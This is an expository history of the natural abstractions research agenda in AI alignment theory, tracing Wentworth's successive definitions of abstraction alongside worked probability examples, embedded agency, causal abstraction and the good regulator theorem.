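# The natural abstractions research agenda from 2019 to 2025

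## What the agenda asks, and the mathematics it uses

The natural abstractions agenda is theoretical research on when two minds that learn about the same world will end up with the same concepts, and how anyone could check. "Mind" here means anything that learns to predict its surroundings, including a neural network. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), began the agenda in 2019, and David Lorell later joined him.

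An abstraction, in this work, is a short summary that stands in for a great deal of detail. Wentworth pointed out in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, that a water bottle contains roughly 6 × 10²³ particles, yet six numbers are enough to fix its position and orientation. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that the world has many such low-dimensional summaries (ones that take few numbers), that a wide range of minds will learn them, and that they match most human concepts. Wentworth set it out in full in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) and called it an empirical claim that nobody yet had the tools to test.

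Testing whether two minds share a concept is hard because they can agree on every prediction and still differ internally. Wentworth (2024), in *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, imagines Alice and Bob looking at the same list of numbers. Alice models them as rolls of one biased die, while Bob uses a large, messy neural network. Both models give the same odds on every bet. Alice's model contains a quantity she calls the die's bias, but no bet can show whether Bob's network contains it too. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, link this difficulty to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who popularised the point that theories with identical testable consequences can have quite different internal structure. Wentworth and Lorell look for a condition that Alice can check in her own model and that guarantees her concept is a function of whatever Bob uses.

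The way people learn words gives some reason to expect agreement anyway. A one-megabyte image has 8 million bits, so there are 2^(2^8,000,000) ways to sort all possible images into "dog" and "not dog". Identifying an arbitrary one of these would take around 2^8,000,000 labelled examples, but people usually work out what a speaker means by "dog" from one to five. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, infer that people have ruled out nearly all the possible meanings before they hear the word, because they already notice the same few candidate "things" and only have to learn which one the word refers to.

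This argument seems convincing for people but is weaker for machines. Humans share a brain design and much of their upbringing, and *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* (2026), an explainer by a researcher new to the agenda, acknowledges that nobody knows how far the agreement extends to other kinds of agent. It adds that language models have mostly observed text, so it isn't obvious that they have been learning about the same environment as humans. For machines, Wentworth and Lorell rely on other evidence, such as the human-interpretable structure that researchers find inside neural networks and a 2024 paper by Huh and colleagues suggesting that different networks converge on common internal representations.

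Alignment researchers care about natural abstractions because people describe what they want in high-level terms. *The Pointers Problem* (2020), also by Wentworth, observes that human values concern trees, cars and other people, all of which we infer from raw sense data, and that people held such values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. An AI's model of the world may contain nothing that corresponds to "tree". Asking people to rate outcomes doesn't solve this problem. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds, and the person gives low ratings to those with mass graves in them. The AI may learn that people want mass killings to be hidden, when the person cares about the killings themselves. To act on that concern, the AI needs some counterpart of the person's concept. There may be no counterpart, since people can care about things that don't exist, such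 as the happiness of ghosts. Researchers who try to read a network's internals face the same problem in reverse, since they need to match what they find to things people recognise.

Between 2019 and 2024 Wentworth, later with Lorell, defined abstraction in four successive ways:

- Late 2019, *What is Abstraction?*: an abstraction keeps exactly the information that answers some class of queries.
- Early 2020, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*: it keeps the information that is relevant to things far away.
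- 2022, *Abstractions as Redundant Information*: it is information that many separate parts of a system each carry.
- 2023 to 2024, natural latents: it is a variable that accounts for everything the parts have in common and that one can work out from the parts.

All four rest on the same probability theory. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* attributes to Wentworth the view that a probabilistic model often approximates a mind's behaviour well, and that the fit should improve as the mind comes under more pressure to predict accurately. This view doesn't require brains or networks to literally store tables of probabilities. Coins are enough to explain the tools, but they don't settle whether the tools also apply to dogs and pencils. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) complains of hand-waving in the agenda's links between its mathematics and its examples.

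### Distributions, independence and graphs

Suppose a bag holds two coins that look alike. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it twice.

A probability distribution over several variables assigns a probability to every combination of their values. The two flips have four combinations. Two heads has probability ½ × 0.9 × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41, and so does two tails. Heads then tails has probability 0.09, as does tails then heads. The probability of any event involving the flips can be computed from this table, but the table doubles in size with each extra flip.

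Two variables are independent if their joint probabilities are just the products of the separate ones. These flips fail that test. Each comes up heads half the time, so independence would give two heads a probability of 0.25, well short of 0.41. Having seen one head, an observer should put the chance of another at 0.41 / 0.5 = 82%. Once the observer knows which coin is in play, though, the first flip has nothing more to teach. With the heads-heavy coin, two heads has probability 0.81, which is exactly 0.9 × 0.9. The flips are conditionally independent given the coin. In symbols, with Λ for the coin and X₁ and X₂ for the flips,

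P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

A causal graph represents this with an arrow from the coin to each flip and no arrow between the flips. Each variable depends directly only on the variables with arrows into it, so the probability of the coin and both flips together is P(Λ) × P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). For the coin and ten flips, a full probability table has 2,048 entries, while the graph needs only 21 numbers, one for the draw and two for each flip. If the arrows are read as causal, the graph also shows what an intervention would do. Turning the coin over by hand after the first flip lands changes X₁ but not X₂, even though the two flips are correlated.

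Wentworth and Lorell use these diagrams in a slightly unusual way, starting with a distribution and asking whether it satisfies a graph, meaning whether it factors according to the graph's arrows. An arrow allows dependence but doesn't require it, so the distribution of mutually independent variables satisfies every graph over them.

### Measuring information in bits

Entropy measures uncertainty. The entropy of a variable X, measured in bits, is H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x). A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. A flip of the heads-heavy coin has only 0.47 bits because the result is usually heads, and a flip of a two-headed coin has 0 bits.

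Mutual information, written I(X; Y), is the average number of bits by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Before the first flip, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about which coin came out of the bag. Whichever way the flip lands, the odds become 9 to 1 and 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the flip carries 0.53 bits of information about the coin. The two flips carry 0.32 bits about each other, but none once the coin is known, because they are conditionally independent given the coin.

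Processing a record can't add information about what was recorded. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and a clerk writes down the result, getting it wrong one time in ten. A second clerk, who never saw the toss, copies the first clerk's record with the same error rate. The record has 0.53 bits of information about the toss, and the copy has 0.32. A copy of the copy has 0.20, and the tenth document in the chain has less than 0.01.

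The reason takes one line of algebra. Write X for the toss, Y for the record and Z for the copy, and count in two different orders what Y and Z together reveal about X:

I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z).

The second term is zero, because the copy adds no information about X for someone who already has the record. So I(X; Z) equals I(X; Y) minus a quantity that is never negative, which means it can't exceed I(X; Y). In this example, I(X; Z) = 0.53 − 0.21 = 0.32. This is the data processing inequality, and it holds whatever method the second clerk uses.

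Measuring information in bits doesn't account for how hard the information is to use. If the first clerk encrypts the record with a reversible code, it still carries 0.53 bits about the toss, though a reader without the key may get nothing from it. A commenter on *What is Abstraction?* asked whether such scrambled information would still count as an abstraction. Wentworth replied that he was generally assuming unlimited computing power, and that he expected a computationally limited version of probability theory to give a similar notion that excludes badly scrambled information. Assuming unlimited computing power is an idealisation, because the theory is about minds, all of which have limited computing power.

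### Measuring how wrong a model is

Real systems rarely satisfy a graph exactly, so the agenda needs a measure of how far off one is. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If P is the true distribution and Q an approximation to it,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)].

Suppose someone treats the two flips from the bag as independent and fair, giving each of the four outcomes a probability of 0.25. The divergence is 0.82 × log₂(0.41 / 0.25) + 0.18 × log₂(0.09 / 0.25), or 0.32 bits. After ten fresh draws from the bag, with two flips each, the evidence for the true model will average 3.2 bits, or odds of about nine to one. The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and swapping P and Q gives 0.38 bits.

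The divergence of 0.32 equals the mutual information between the flips because it measures the dependence that the mistaken model leaves out. Wentworth and Lorell say that a distribution satisfies a graph to within ε bits if the divergence between the distribution and its factored version is at most ε. This lets them bound the error in a conclusion by adding up the errors in its approximate premises.

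The same measure covers the claim that one variable is *nearly* a function of another. For "Y is a function of X", the error is H(Y | X), the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. In a worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whichever side came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips of the same coin. Before any flips, every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Once the second batch is known, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median remain on average. Most of that comes from coins within about 0.03 of fair, where the two medians can easily disagree. Such coins make up about 6% of the possibilities.

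### Latent variables and sufficient statistics

A latent variable, or latent, is a quantity in a model that people don't observe directly but that helps explain what they do observe. In the bag example, the flips are observable and the coin's identity is latent. Most everyday concepts are latents, even those that seem directly observable. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* gives the example of a ball. The eye receives a pattern of light, from which the viewer infers "this ball." "Balls in general" is a collection of expectations about roundness and bouncing, and is even further removed from the senses.

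The value of a latent can be almost certain even though it is hidden. After one flip, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain about which coin came out of the bag, and after ten flips, about 0.003 bits remain.

Latents belong to models, so Alice and Bob can make the same predictions with different latents. Suppose Alice explains pairs of flips with the hidden coin, while Bob doesn't know about the bag. In his model, the first flip is fair and the second matches it 82% of the time. Both models give the four outcomes probabilities of 0.41, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.41, so no number of separate two-flip trials will favour one model over the other. But Bob's model has no variable corresponding to Alice's coin. The closest is the first flip, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the coin, and by the data processing inequality, no calculation Bob performs on that flip can reduce this uncertainty.

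The last tool is the sufficient statistic, a summary of some data that keeps all the information the data contained about a particular unknown. For flips of a coin from the bag, the number of heads is sufficient for the question of which coin it is. Any sequence of ten flips with seven heads favours the heads-heavy coin by 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1, whatever order the heads came in. The 1,024 possible sequences can therefore be reduced to 11 possible counts without losing any information about which coin it is. Keeping only the majority side would lose information, because six heads out of ten is also a majority but favours the heads-heavy coin by only 81 to 1.

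Whether a summary is sufficient depends on the question. Someone who keeps the count of heads and throws away the sequence knows as much about the coin's bias as before, but if asked whether the third flip was heads, they can only say that the chance is 70%.

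## Abstraction as the missing piece in a theory of embedded agents, 2019 to 2020

Wentworth took up abstraction to solve a different problem, that of describing an agent that is part of the world it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant had laid out that problem in *Embedded Agency* (2019). Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the theory of AI alignment.

Their first character, Alexei, plays a video game, which he sees only through a screen and affects only through a controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game it might turn out to be, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in it. The second character, Emmy, lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She has no screen or controller, and she is made of the same stuff as her surroundings. She is also smaller than they are, so she can't store an accurate,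 detailed model of them.

Standard theories of rational choice describe Alexei. The extreme case is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis and rules out those that conflict with its observations. No computer could run AIXI, so it is in effect bigger than any world it considers. Emmy can't reason this way because she has no room for even one complete hypothesis. Many guarantees about Bayesian reasoning assume that the truth is among the hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant warn that without this assumption, probabilities may be miscalibrated and estimates of latent variables bad.

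Demski and Garrabrant divide Emmy's difficulties into four overlapping problems. She has to choose actions even though her choice is itself a fact about the world. She has to model a world bigger than she is. She has to trust her successors, including her future self, to keep her goals, and she has to stop her own parts from working against her. The second problem includes the need for high-level models, which contain objects such as tables and chairs. Demski and Garrabrant say that standard probability theory handles this need poorly. It is as if Emmy had several causal graphs of the same world, some more accurate than others, and no account of when to switch between them or what to do when they conflict. Demski and Garrabrant treated this as one problem among many, but Wentworth came to think that most of the others depended on it.

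### Bacteria and markets

Wentworth said in the AXRP interview that he had come to the same subject from biology and finance. Biologists say that the bacterium *E. coli* gathers information, keeps a model of its surroundings and makes decisions. When someone drops a sugar cube into a tray of *E. coli*, the bacteria all end up near it. Each cell removes phosphate groups from sensor molecules on its surface at a steady rate and attaches new ones when a sensor meets sugar. If the sugar level stays constant, the number of phosphates drifts back to a baseline, so in practice the number tracks whether sugar is rising or falling. The cell keeps swimming while the sugar level rises, but when the level falls, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction.

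Biologists describe this mechanism with equations containing concentrations, rates and a few feedback loops, none of them labelled "goal" or "model". Because the cell has about 4,400 genes, the full set of equations is as hard to read as the inside of a neural network. Wentworth wanted a procedure for deriving the cell's world model, if it has one, from these equations.

Wentworth was also studying financial markets. According to the efficient market hypothesis, traders can't reliably extract money from a market. Coherence theorems in decision theory show, roughly, that anything that trades and can't be drained of money acts as if it were maximising expected utility. He therefore expected a market to have a utility function, but when he looked for it, he found an existing result, the non-existence of a representative agent, which shows that even an ideal market need not have one.

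This is because a market's preferences depend on its history. If the traders in a market together hold 100 shares each of Apple and Google, and later hold 150 of each, they may then be willing to swap the stocks one for one, or they may want two Google shares for each Apple share, depending on which traders got rich in between. For example, suppose a market has two traders, one who always keeps five-sixths of her wealth in Apple and the rest in Google, and one who does the reverse. If they are equally rich, the stocks trade one for one. If the Apple enthusiast has three-quarters of the wealth, two-thirds of all the money is in Apple, and an Apple share costs two Google shares. The coherence theorems assume, without saying so, that preferences don't depend on history in this way. Wentworth took this as evidence that looking at real systems can correct the mathematics of ideal agents.

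The link to abstraction came from asking where an agent ends. The laws of physics don't define a boundary between a bacterium and the water around it, yet drawing one is obviously useful. Wentworth concluded that an agent is itself an abstraction, and that its boundary is where this abstraction meets the rest of the world.

Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, objected that people can understand agents without a general theory of abstraction, just as they can without a philosophy of language. Wentworth agreed that this was possible, since physicists had defined force and pressure without such a theory, and he expected agency to have a similarly clean definition. But finding definitions one at a time is slow. Claude Shannon, whom Wentworth called a once-in-50-or-100-years genius, took ten years to formalise the four or five concepts behind information theory. Wentworth was betting that studying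 abstraction first would be faster.

### The argument of August 2019

Wentworth claimed in *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (August 2019) that the problems of embedded agents mostly reduce to problems of abstraction. He explained the intuition behind this claim but didn't offer a proof.

He began with world models. A street map of New York can't record the position of every atom in the streets, so it has to leave things out. (A sufficiently symmetrical world might compress perfectly into a smaller map, but he doubted that this applied to most real systems.) An agent smaller than its world likewise needs a map that omits most of the detail, but to be useful, the map must still allow some accurate predictions. This is true almost by definition, and the hard part is answering the questions it raises. Which questions can someone answer with a given map? How does someone translate a question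 about the territory into one about the map? Which territories have large classes of questions that someone can answer with a small map? How can a builder use a map of the streets and a map of the water mains together consistently?

Decisions add further requirements, because to choose well, an agent has to consider what would happen if it took actions that it won't take. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the $5, it gives taking the $10 a probability of zero, and the usual formula for what would follow from that action divides zero by zero. Wentworth concluded that the agent's map has to be a causal model. In a causal graph, the agent can set its own action directly and trace the consequences, however unlikely the action was. This only helps if changing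 something on the map corresponds to changing something in the territory, and if the agent knows which part of the map represents its own choices. Wentworth left other questions for later, such as how an agent should treat copies of itself.

Self-reference arises because the map is in the world and the world can react to it. If enough drivers follow a traffic app's advice to take an empty road, the road fills up. Wentworth suggested that the app would be most accurate if it chose at random between a few routes, as players do in some games. But he acknowledged that nobody had defined the game or what the app was trying to maximise, and he hoped a theory of ordinary maps would do so. An agent that improves its own map-making has a harder problem, since it must carry its goals over from a map it no longer trusts. An agent that rewrites its code just to run faster doesn't need a new map. Wentworth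 granted that abstraction would explain little about such cases, though he thought they were usually easier.

Finally, an agent may have parts that are also agents. To reason about them, it needs an algorithm for finding map-makers in a world described only in terms of physical parts. This is the *E. coli* question again. Wentworth thought alignment depends on the same ability, because someone eventually has to point an AI at a human and tell it to work out what that human wants.

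The reduction to abstraction is much closer for world models than for the other problems. For decisions and self-reference, it turns an unsolved problem into a list of properties that a theory of abstraction should have, without showing that any theory could have them all. One commenter also noted that in games with hidden information, finding the best simplified version of a game typically takes at least as much computation as solving the full game. If that is true in general, an agent too small to model the world may also be too small to find its best map.

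### Demski's objection and the dice

Demski replied in the comments that studying ordinary maps first could mislead Wentworth, because self-reference may change what kind of thing a belief is. Someone who thinks only about tables and weather can treat every statement as true or false. "This sentence is not true" cannot consistently be either, and handling it may require a logic with a different notion of truth.

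Probability could have the same problem. An agent might give an event a 50% chance because it lacks information, or be forced to because the event depends on the agent's own prediction in a way that would make any definite prediction wrong. Demski suspected that these two cases are fundamentally different. Reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that randomise their answers wherever they would otherwise contradict themselves, keep ordinary probability workable but are wildly unrealistic. Logical inductors, algorithms that gradually improve their beliefs about mathematics, can run on a computer but look quite different from ordinary probability. Demski thought the same worry might apply to abstraction. He said that many tempting simplifications are available when self-reference doesn't constrain the theory.

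Wentworth agreed that this was the right problem but was more confident that the answer would look like probability. He expected to find an interpretation that covers both kinds of randomness, and he offered a puzzle in support. Someone rolls two dice and then wants to forget their sum while remembering as much as possible about everything else. Remembering the difference between the dice doesn't work, because it can reveal the sum. If the difference is five, the dice must be a six and a one, which add up to seven.

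Another commenter found a method that works. If the roll was 3 and 5, you make a list with that pair as the entry for eight and a random pair with the right sum for each of the other ten possible sums. You then remember only the list. Wentworth added that each entry should carry the original probability of its sum, so the pair 3 and 5 gets 5/36. The list reveals nothing about which sum came up, but it shows what the pair would have been for each sum. A roll of two dice has 5.17 bits of entropy, of which the sum accounts for 3.27. The list keeps the other 1.90 bits, which is the most any method could keep.

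The puzzle shows that a mind may need to randomise its beliefs just to discard information, even when there is no paradox. This doesn't establish that the two kinds of randomness are the same. Demski didn't yet see why randomising would help, and he expected something more fundamental to replace standard game theory.

They also disagreed about where to start. Wentworth pictured the simplest agent as a finite circuit that takes in information, calculates and makes one decision. Demski pictured something more like a flow through a fluid. He thought a limited reasoner could be expected to improve over time but not to get any particular decision right, so a theory of agents had to be about learning. Wentworth answered that people could see that cats pursue goals long before anyone knew about evolution, and that an agent is easier to describe than the process that produced it. Demski thought this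 overstated the case, because the difference between cats and the deep learning systems of the time seemed to him to be mostly a matter of learning. Even so, he didn't think it was a mistake to study abstraction in the simpler setting, and he encouraged Wentworth to continue if he was making progress.

### The first definition

Four months later, *What is Abstraction?* put the idea into mathematical form. The definition starts with a concrete model, which describes a system in full detail, and a class of queries, which are statements whose probabilities someone wants to know. The abstraction is the smallest model that still gives the right answers. With M for the concrete model, M′ for the abstract one and Q for the class of queries,

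P(q | M′) = P(q | M) for every q in Q,

and M′ contains no information beyond what this requires. The complete list of answers is itself a minimal model, because anything that allows someone to work out the answers must contain at least as much information as they do. In effect, this is a sufficient statistic for a whole class of questions.

For a street map, the concrete model is the physical city, including details such as potholes. The queries include whether the Metropolitan Museum is less than a mile from the Hudson and whether the shortest route from Times Square to Central Park starts along Broadway. A reader can answer the first by measuring the distance between the museum and the river on the map and multiplying by the scale.

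The smallest adequate model depends on what the reader may ask. If the reader only needs the walking distances between ten landmarks, a table of 45 numbers is enough. If the reader may also ask which street each shortest route starts along, the table needs another 90 entries, one for each pair of start and destination. If a lorry driver wants to know which streets are wide enough, both the table and an ordinary street map fail, because neither records widths. A printed map also contains information that is irrelevant to all of these questions, such as the positions of the atoms in the paper.

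The definition also has to cover vaguer cases. If John tells a friend that he is going to play tennis, the friend can predict that John will probably hit a fuzzy ball in the next hour and probably won't spend it playing a computer game. The sentence is an abstraction of an afternoon that contains far more detail. But the class of queries is hard to specify, except that it includes everything whose probability changes when the friend hears the sentence.

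Wentworth recognised that it was cheating to let the queries be whatever a map happens to have information about, because any map would then be an abstraction of any territory. For example, a list of the potholes on every thirteenth street would be a good abstraction of New York for answering questions about those potholes.

Wentworth's answer was that some abstractions are natural, meaning that a large set of queries about the territory all need roughly the same information. Fluids were one of his favourite examples. The average density and momentum in a small region, together with the same averages in neighbouring regions, are enough to predict what those averages will be next. Someone who also tracks how skewed the particle speeds are will need yet more statistics to predict the skew, while ignoring the density in a few regions leads to wrong predictions for the rest of the fluid. He regarded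 such self-contained sets of statistics as a property of the territory, regardless of who is asking.

One commenter disagreed, saying that ideas are in the mind and that different ideas suit different observations. Another gave a counterexample in which two friends want there to be as many DNA strings as possible whose MD5 hash is a prime number. (MD5 is a standard way to scramble any text into a number.) The friends call such strings "ana", a concept that is vital to them but useless to almost everyone else. It could become useful to other people, such as a detective who knows only that a criminal's DNA is ana and so has reason to test a suspect for it. The commenter concluded that the right summary depends on what people want, just as music compression depends on the limits of human hearing.

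Wentworth called this technically true but less important than it seems. Representing DNA as a string of four letters is useful for a very wide variety of goals, whereas the hashes are useful for few, so agents with different goals will still tend to use the letters. He also pointed out that the shortest complete description of a territory doesn't depend on anyone's goals, and that the methods for producing it often work for lossy compression too. For example, giving common letters shorter codes makes a text file smaller, and this normally still works after someone discards some of the text.

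This reply seems right about DNA, but it needs a way to measure how varied a set of goals is, and the definition doesn't supply one. Counting queries doesn't work, because every k-bit summary settles the same number of yes-or-no questions, 2^(2^k). A one-bit summary settles four, two of which have the same answer whatever the bit is, and this is as true of "ana" as of a bit recording whether the DNA came from a mammal. But knowing that the DNA came from a mammal also changes the probabilities of many other things, such as whether its owner had fur, while knowing that it is ana changes almost none. A better definition would have to account for how the information bears on the rest of the world.

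### Causal graphs

*What is Abstraction?* became the first of 26 forum posts in *Abstraction 2020*, a sequence that Wentworth wrote with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. The sequence's stated aim was a theory of abstraction suitable for embedded agents. These agents need to predict the effects of their actions, so in the early posts Wentworth looked for ways to shrink a detailed causal graph while preserving its predictions about interventions.

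In *Examples of Causal Abstraction* (December 2019), Wentworth collected cases to test the theory against. Some of the clearest come from electrical engineering, where engineers routinely go from electric fields to voltages in wires, then to high and low signals, logic gates, arithmetic and software. Feedback is more awkward because the physical system has influences running both ways, yet a graph with a single arrow from a thermostat's dial to the room's temperature makes the right predictions. Turning up the dial warms the room, but warming the room with a fire doesn't move the dial. Fluids are the hardest case, because particles move around and collide with different neighbours, so the arrows in the detailed graph keep changing.

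Some graphs even contain parts that detect interventions. Suppose several accurate sensors measure the same quantity, and a detector lights up if one disagrees with the others. The detector normally stays dark, but it will probably light up if someone sets one sensor by hand. An agent that uses such a graph to imagine what would happen if one sensor read differently will therefore imagine a world in which the detector is lit.

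A commenter on the same post expected that if an algorithm searched for whatever set of approximations worked best, the result would be alien, and humans wouldn't pick it out as the laws of physics "in a million tries". This directly challenges the natural abstraction hypothesis, and the query-based definition doesn't rule out such a result.

Others had already begun to define abstraction for causal models. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, gave a series of increasingly strict definitions, starting from one by Rubenstein and colleagues. When a commenter recommended the paper, Wentworth replied that he was working on essentially the same problem. The definitions use a function τ, which converts states of the detailed model into states of the high-level one, and a function ω, which does the same for interventions. The two models must agree about what any permitted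 intervention I would do:

P(X_H | do(ω(I))) = P(τ(X_L) | do(I)).

Here X_L and X_H are the variables of the detailed and high-level models, and "do" means carrying out the intervention. For example, a NAND gate is a circuit whose output is low only if both inputs are high. An engineer can apply a high voltage to both input wires and record whether the output voltage counts as high or low, or she can set both inputs to 1 in a logic diagram and calculate that the output is 0. The diagram is a valid abstraction if the two methods always give the same result.

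The loosest definition allows any τ and ω that pass this test. Beckers and Halpern considered that too permissive, so in their "τ-abstraction" τ determines ω. In a stricter version, which they call constructive, each high-level variable also summarises its own separate group of detailed variables. They conjectured that, apart from some technical exceptions, every τ-abstraction that permits all high-level interventions is constructive.

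Wentworth reviewed the paper in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction* and thought the conjecture was probably false. His counterexample was a fluid, since the particles in any one region keep changing and no fixed grouping can describe it. He later withdrew the example in the comments, having realised that a fluid isn't a τ-abstraction of its particles. He proposed another in which the detailed model randomly shuffles a list of variables and the high-level model restores their order. Every variable in the restored list depends on the shuffle, so they can't have separate groups. He was fairly sure this worked but couldn't rule out that another choice of τ would rescue the conjecture.

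The failure of the fluid example was more serious for Wentworth's purposes because it meant that τ-abstraction excluded one of his main examples of a natural abstraction. He concluded that τ-abstraction applied much less widely than he had thought. A commenter pointed to a follow-up paper whose definition requires only approximate agreement, averaged over likely interventions. Under that definition, temperature can be a good abstraction even if it gives bad predictions when someone freezes half a room and sets fire to the other half.

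Wentworth's own posts concentrated on how to discard information from a graph. In one post, a medical sensor takes several noisy measurements and displays roughly their average. Knowing the average is enough to predict the display. But if the sensor measures temperature and occasionally misfires, readings of 37, 37 and 40 suggest that the patient is at about 37 degrees, while three readings of 38 suggest 38, even though the averages are equal. Wentworth's solution was to summarize the measurements by keeping all the information relevant to the variables immediately around them in the graph, including the patient's true temperature. The rest of the graph can interact with the measurements only through those variables, so the summary will still work if the sensor is part of a much larger system.

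In *How to Throw Away Information in Causal DAGs* (a DAG is a causal graph without loops), he discarded more by giving up on predictions about the immediate surroundings. The procedure is to choose a variable X and a set S of variables near it, including X itself, and replace X with a summary f(X) that satisfies

P(variables outside S | f(X)) = P(variables outside S | X).

If X is the voltage in one wire of a digital circuit, f(X) can be just "high" or "low". That value doesn't help predict the exact voltage in a neighbouring wire at the same moment, but it is all that matters about X further away in the circuit or later in time.

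When a summary f(X) replaces X, the variables that depended directly on X must all use the same value in its place. Suppose X can be −1, 0 or 1, and f(X) is its square. If f(X) is 1, they can all use 1 or all use −1. If some use 1 and others use −1, the result may be a combination that could never occur in the original system. Wentworth avoided this by choosing one representative value for each summary, such as the supply voltage for "high".

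This construction greatly reduces the cheating problem. The queries are all the questions about variables outside S, so nobody can tailor them to a particular map. Someone still has to choose S, but that leaves much less freedom than choosing every query. The construction also lets users tell which questions a map can answer without checking each one against the concrete model. By June 2020, Wentworth was describing this ability as necessary for abstraction to be useful.

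Wentworth's later work kept the emphasis on distant variables but dropped the class of queries. Its definitions place conditions on probability distributions and do not require a summary to predict the effects of interventions. Other researchers continued to develop causal abstraction and began applying it to neural networks. Wentworth had planned to extend the theory to maps that include themselves, but he had not done so by 2022, when he told AXRP that he was mostly not yet dealing with agents explicitly.

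## Selection theorems and why agents need world models

The work on causal graphs was about how an agent could summarise a world too big for it to store. But researchers have built many artificial agents that apparently do their tasks without any internal model, so it isn't obvious that a bacterium or a neural network needs a summary. Wentworth approached this question by asking what kinds of system result from evolution, training or competition. In *Selection Theorems* (September 2021), he defined a selection theorem as any result about what kind of agent a selection process tends to produce in a broad class of environments.

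John Wentworth was interested in selection theorems before they had that name. He started with bacteria and markets, turned to abstraction in 2019, and worked out his main example of a selection theorem in February 2021. In May 2022 he told the AXRP podcast that "selection theorems" was a bad name.

A selection theorem specifies a selection process, an environment, and the structure of the agents that result. Wentworth calls this structure the agent's type signature, a term from programming. It covers the agent's main components, their inputs and outputs, and how they relate to the physical system that implements them. Most existing theorems establish only part of the type signature. Many don't mention selection and show only that one design outperforms the alternatives, so the reader has to add the assumption that selection will favour it.

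The coherence theorems imply that a selection process that can find better strategies should weed out agents that don't bet like utility maximisers, but they don't establish what happens inside the agents that remain. To cover markets as well, Wentworth conjectured that the right description is a committee of utility maximisers, each with its own probabilities, but he had proved only a version without uncertainty.

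The Kelly criterion, a rule for how much to bet, is more directly about selection. Suppose traders can repeatedly bet any share of their wealth, at even odds, on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Betting everything on heads each time gives the highest expected wealth, but leaves only a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten bets. A trader who bets 40% each time loses about 0.2% per bet in the long run, while one who bets 20% gains about 2%. Betting 20% maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, and with probability 1 no other strategy grows wealth faster in the long run. Wentworth observed in *Some Existing Selection Theorems* (2021) that this tells us which traders to expect in such a market, but gives no philosophical reason to value wealth logarithmically.

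### The theorem of 1970

Both examples concern behaviour. To reach a conclusion about what is inside an agent, Wentworth went back to Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). The paper claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic to the system it regulates, meaning the two have matching structure.

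Conant and Ashby proved something much weaker. Let S be the state of the system, R the regulator's action and Z the outcome, which depends on both. They call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of Z as low as possible. Suppose that in some state, a regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another. It could lower the entropy by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall, so it isn't optimal. An optimal regulator therefore produces a single outcome in each state. Several actions may lead to that outcome, but choosing among them at random adds needless complexity, so the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in the same state. This makes R a function of S, which is all that "model" means in the theorem.

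Wentworth thought the paper's title and summary might be the most misleading he had seen in mathematics. The proof assumes that the regulator sees S perfectly, so a device that just copies its input to its output counts as a model of the system, however complicated the system is. A device that ignores its input and always does the same thing would count too.

A commenter on Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) also objected to using low entropy as a standard of success. If a city's streets tend to fill with rubbish, a regulator that can't reliably keep them clean might get the most predictable outcome by doing nothing. Wentworth replied that choosing a suitable variable to regulate can turn utility maximisation into entropy minimisation, but he agreed that the original proof doesn't cover this.

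His own version uses expected utility. He first replaced the regulator's perfect view of S with evidence X, which may leave S uncertain. When the evidence is x, the best action r is the one that maximises

Σₛ P(s | x) Σ_z u(z) P(z | r, s),

where u(z) is the utility of outcome z. The evidence enters this formula only through P(s | x), the posterior, which is the probability of each state given the evidence. If two pieces of evidence lead to the same posterior, they pose exactly the same problem, so a regulator with no needless variation will respond to them in the same way. It acts as if it had calculated the posterior and thrown the evidence away. Wentworth wasn't sure whether this also held for minimising entropy, a case that *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later settled.

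Even this result implies little about the regulator's internals, because a table listing the right action for every possible piece of evidence would satisfy it without calculating anything.

### How limited memory forces a model

Wentworth's solution was to give the regulator information in two stages. It first sees X and stores something about it in a memory, M. It then loses access to X and has to act using only M and a second input, Y. Y determines how the regulator's actions will affect the outcome or, in Wentworth's terms, chooses the game.

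*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* gives four conditions under which M must be a model:

- The regulator makes the best possible decisions, as measured by expected utility.
- It has to keep information from the first stage until it acts.
- Memory is costly, so M contains as little information as good decisions allow.
- The games are varied enough that, whenever two pieces of evidence give different posteriors, the best action differs in at least one game.

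The conclusion is that for any two pieces of evidence x and x′,

M(x) = M(x′) if and only if P(S | x) = P(S | x′).

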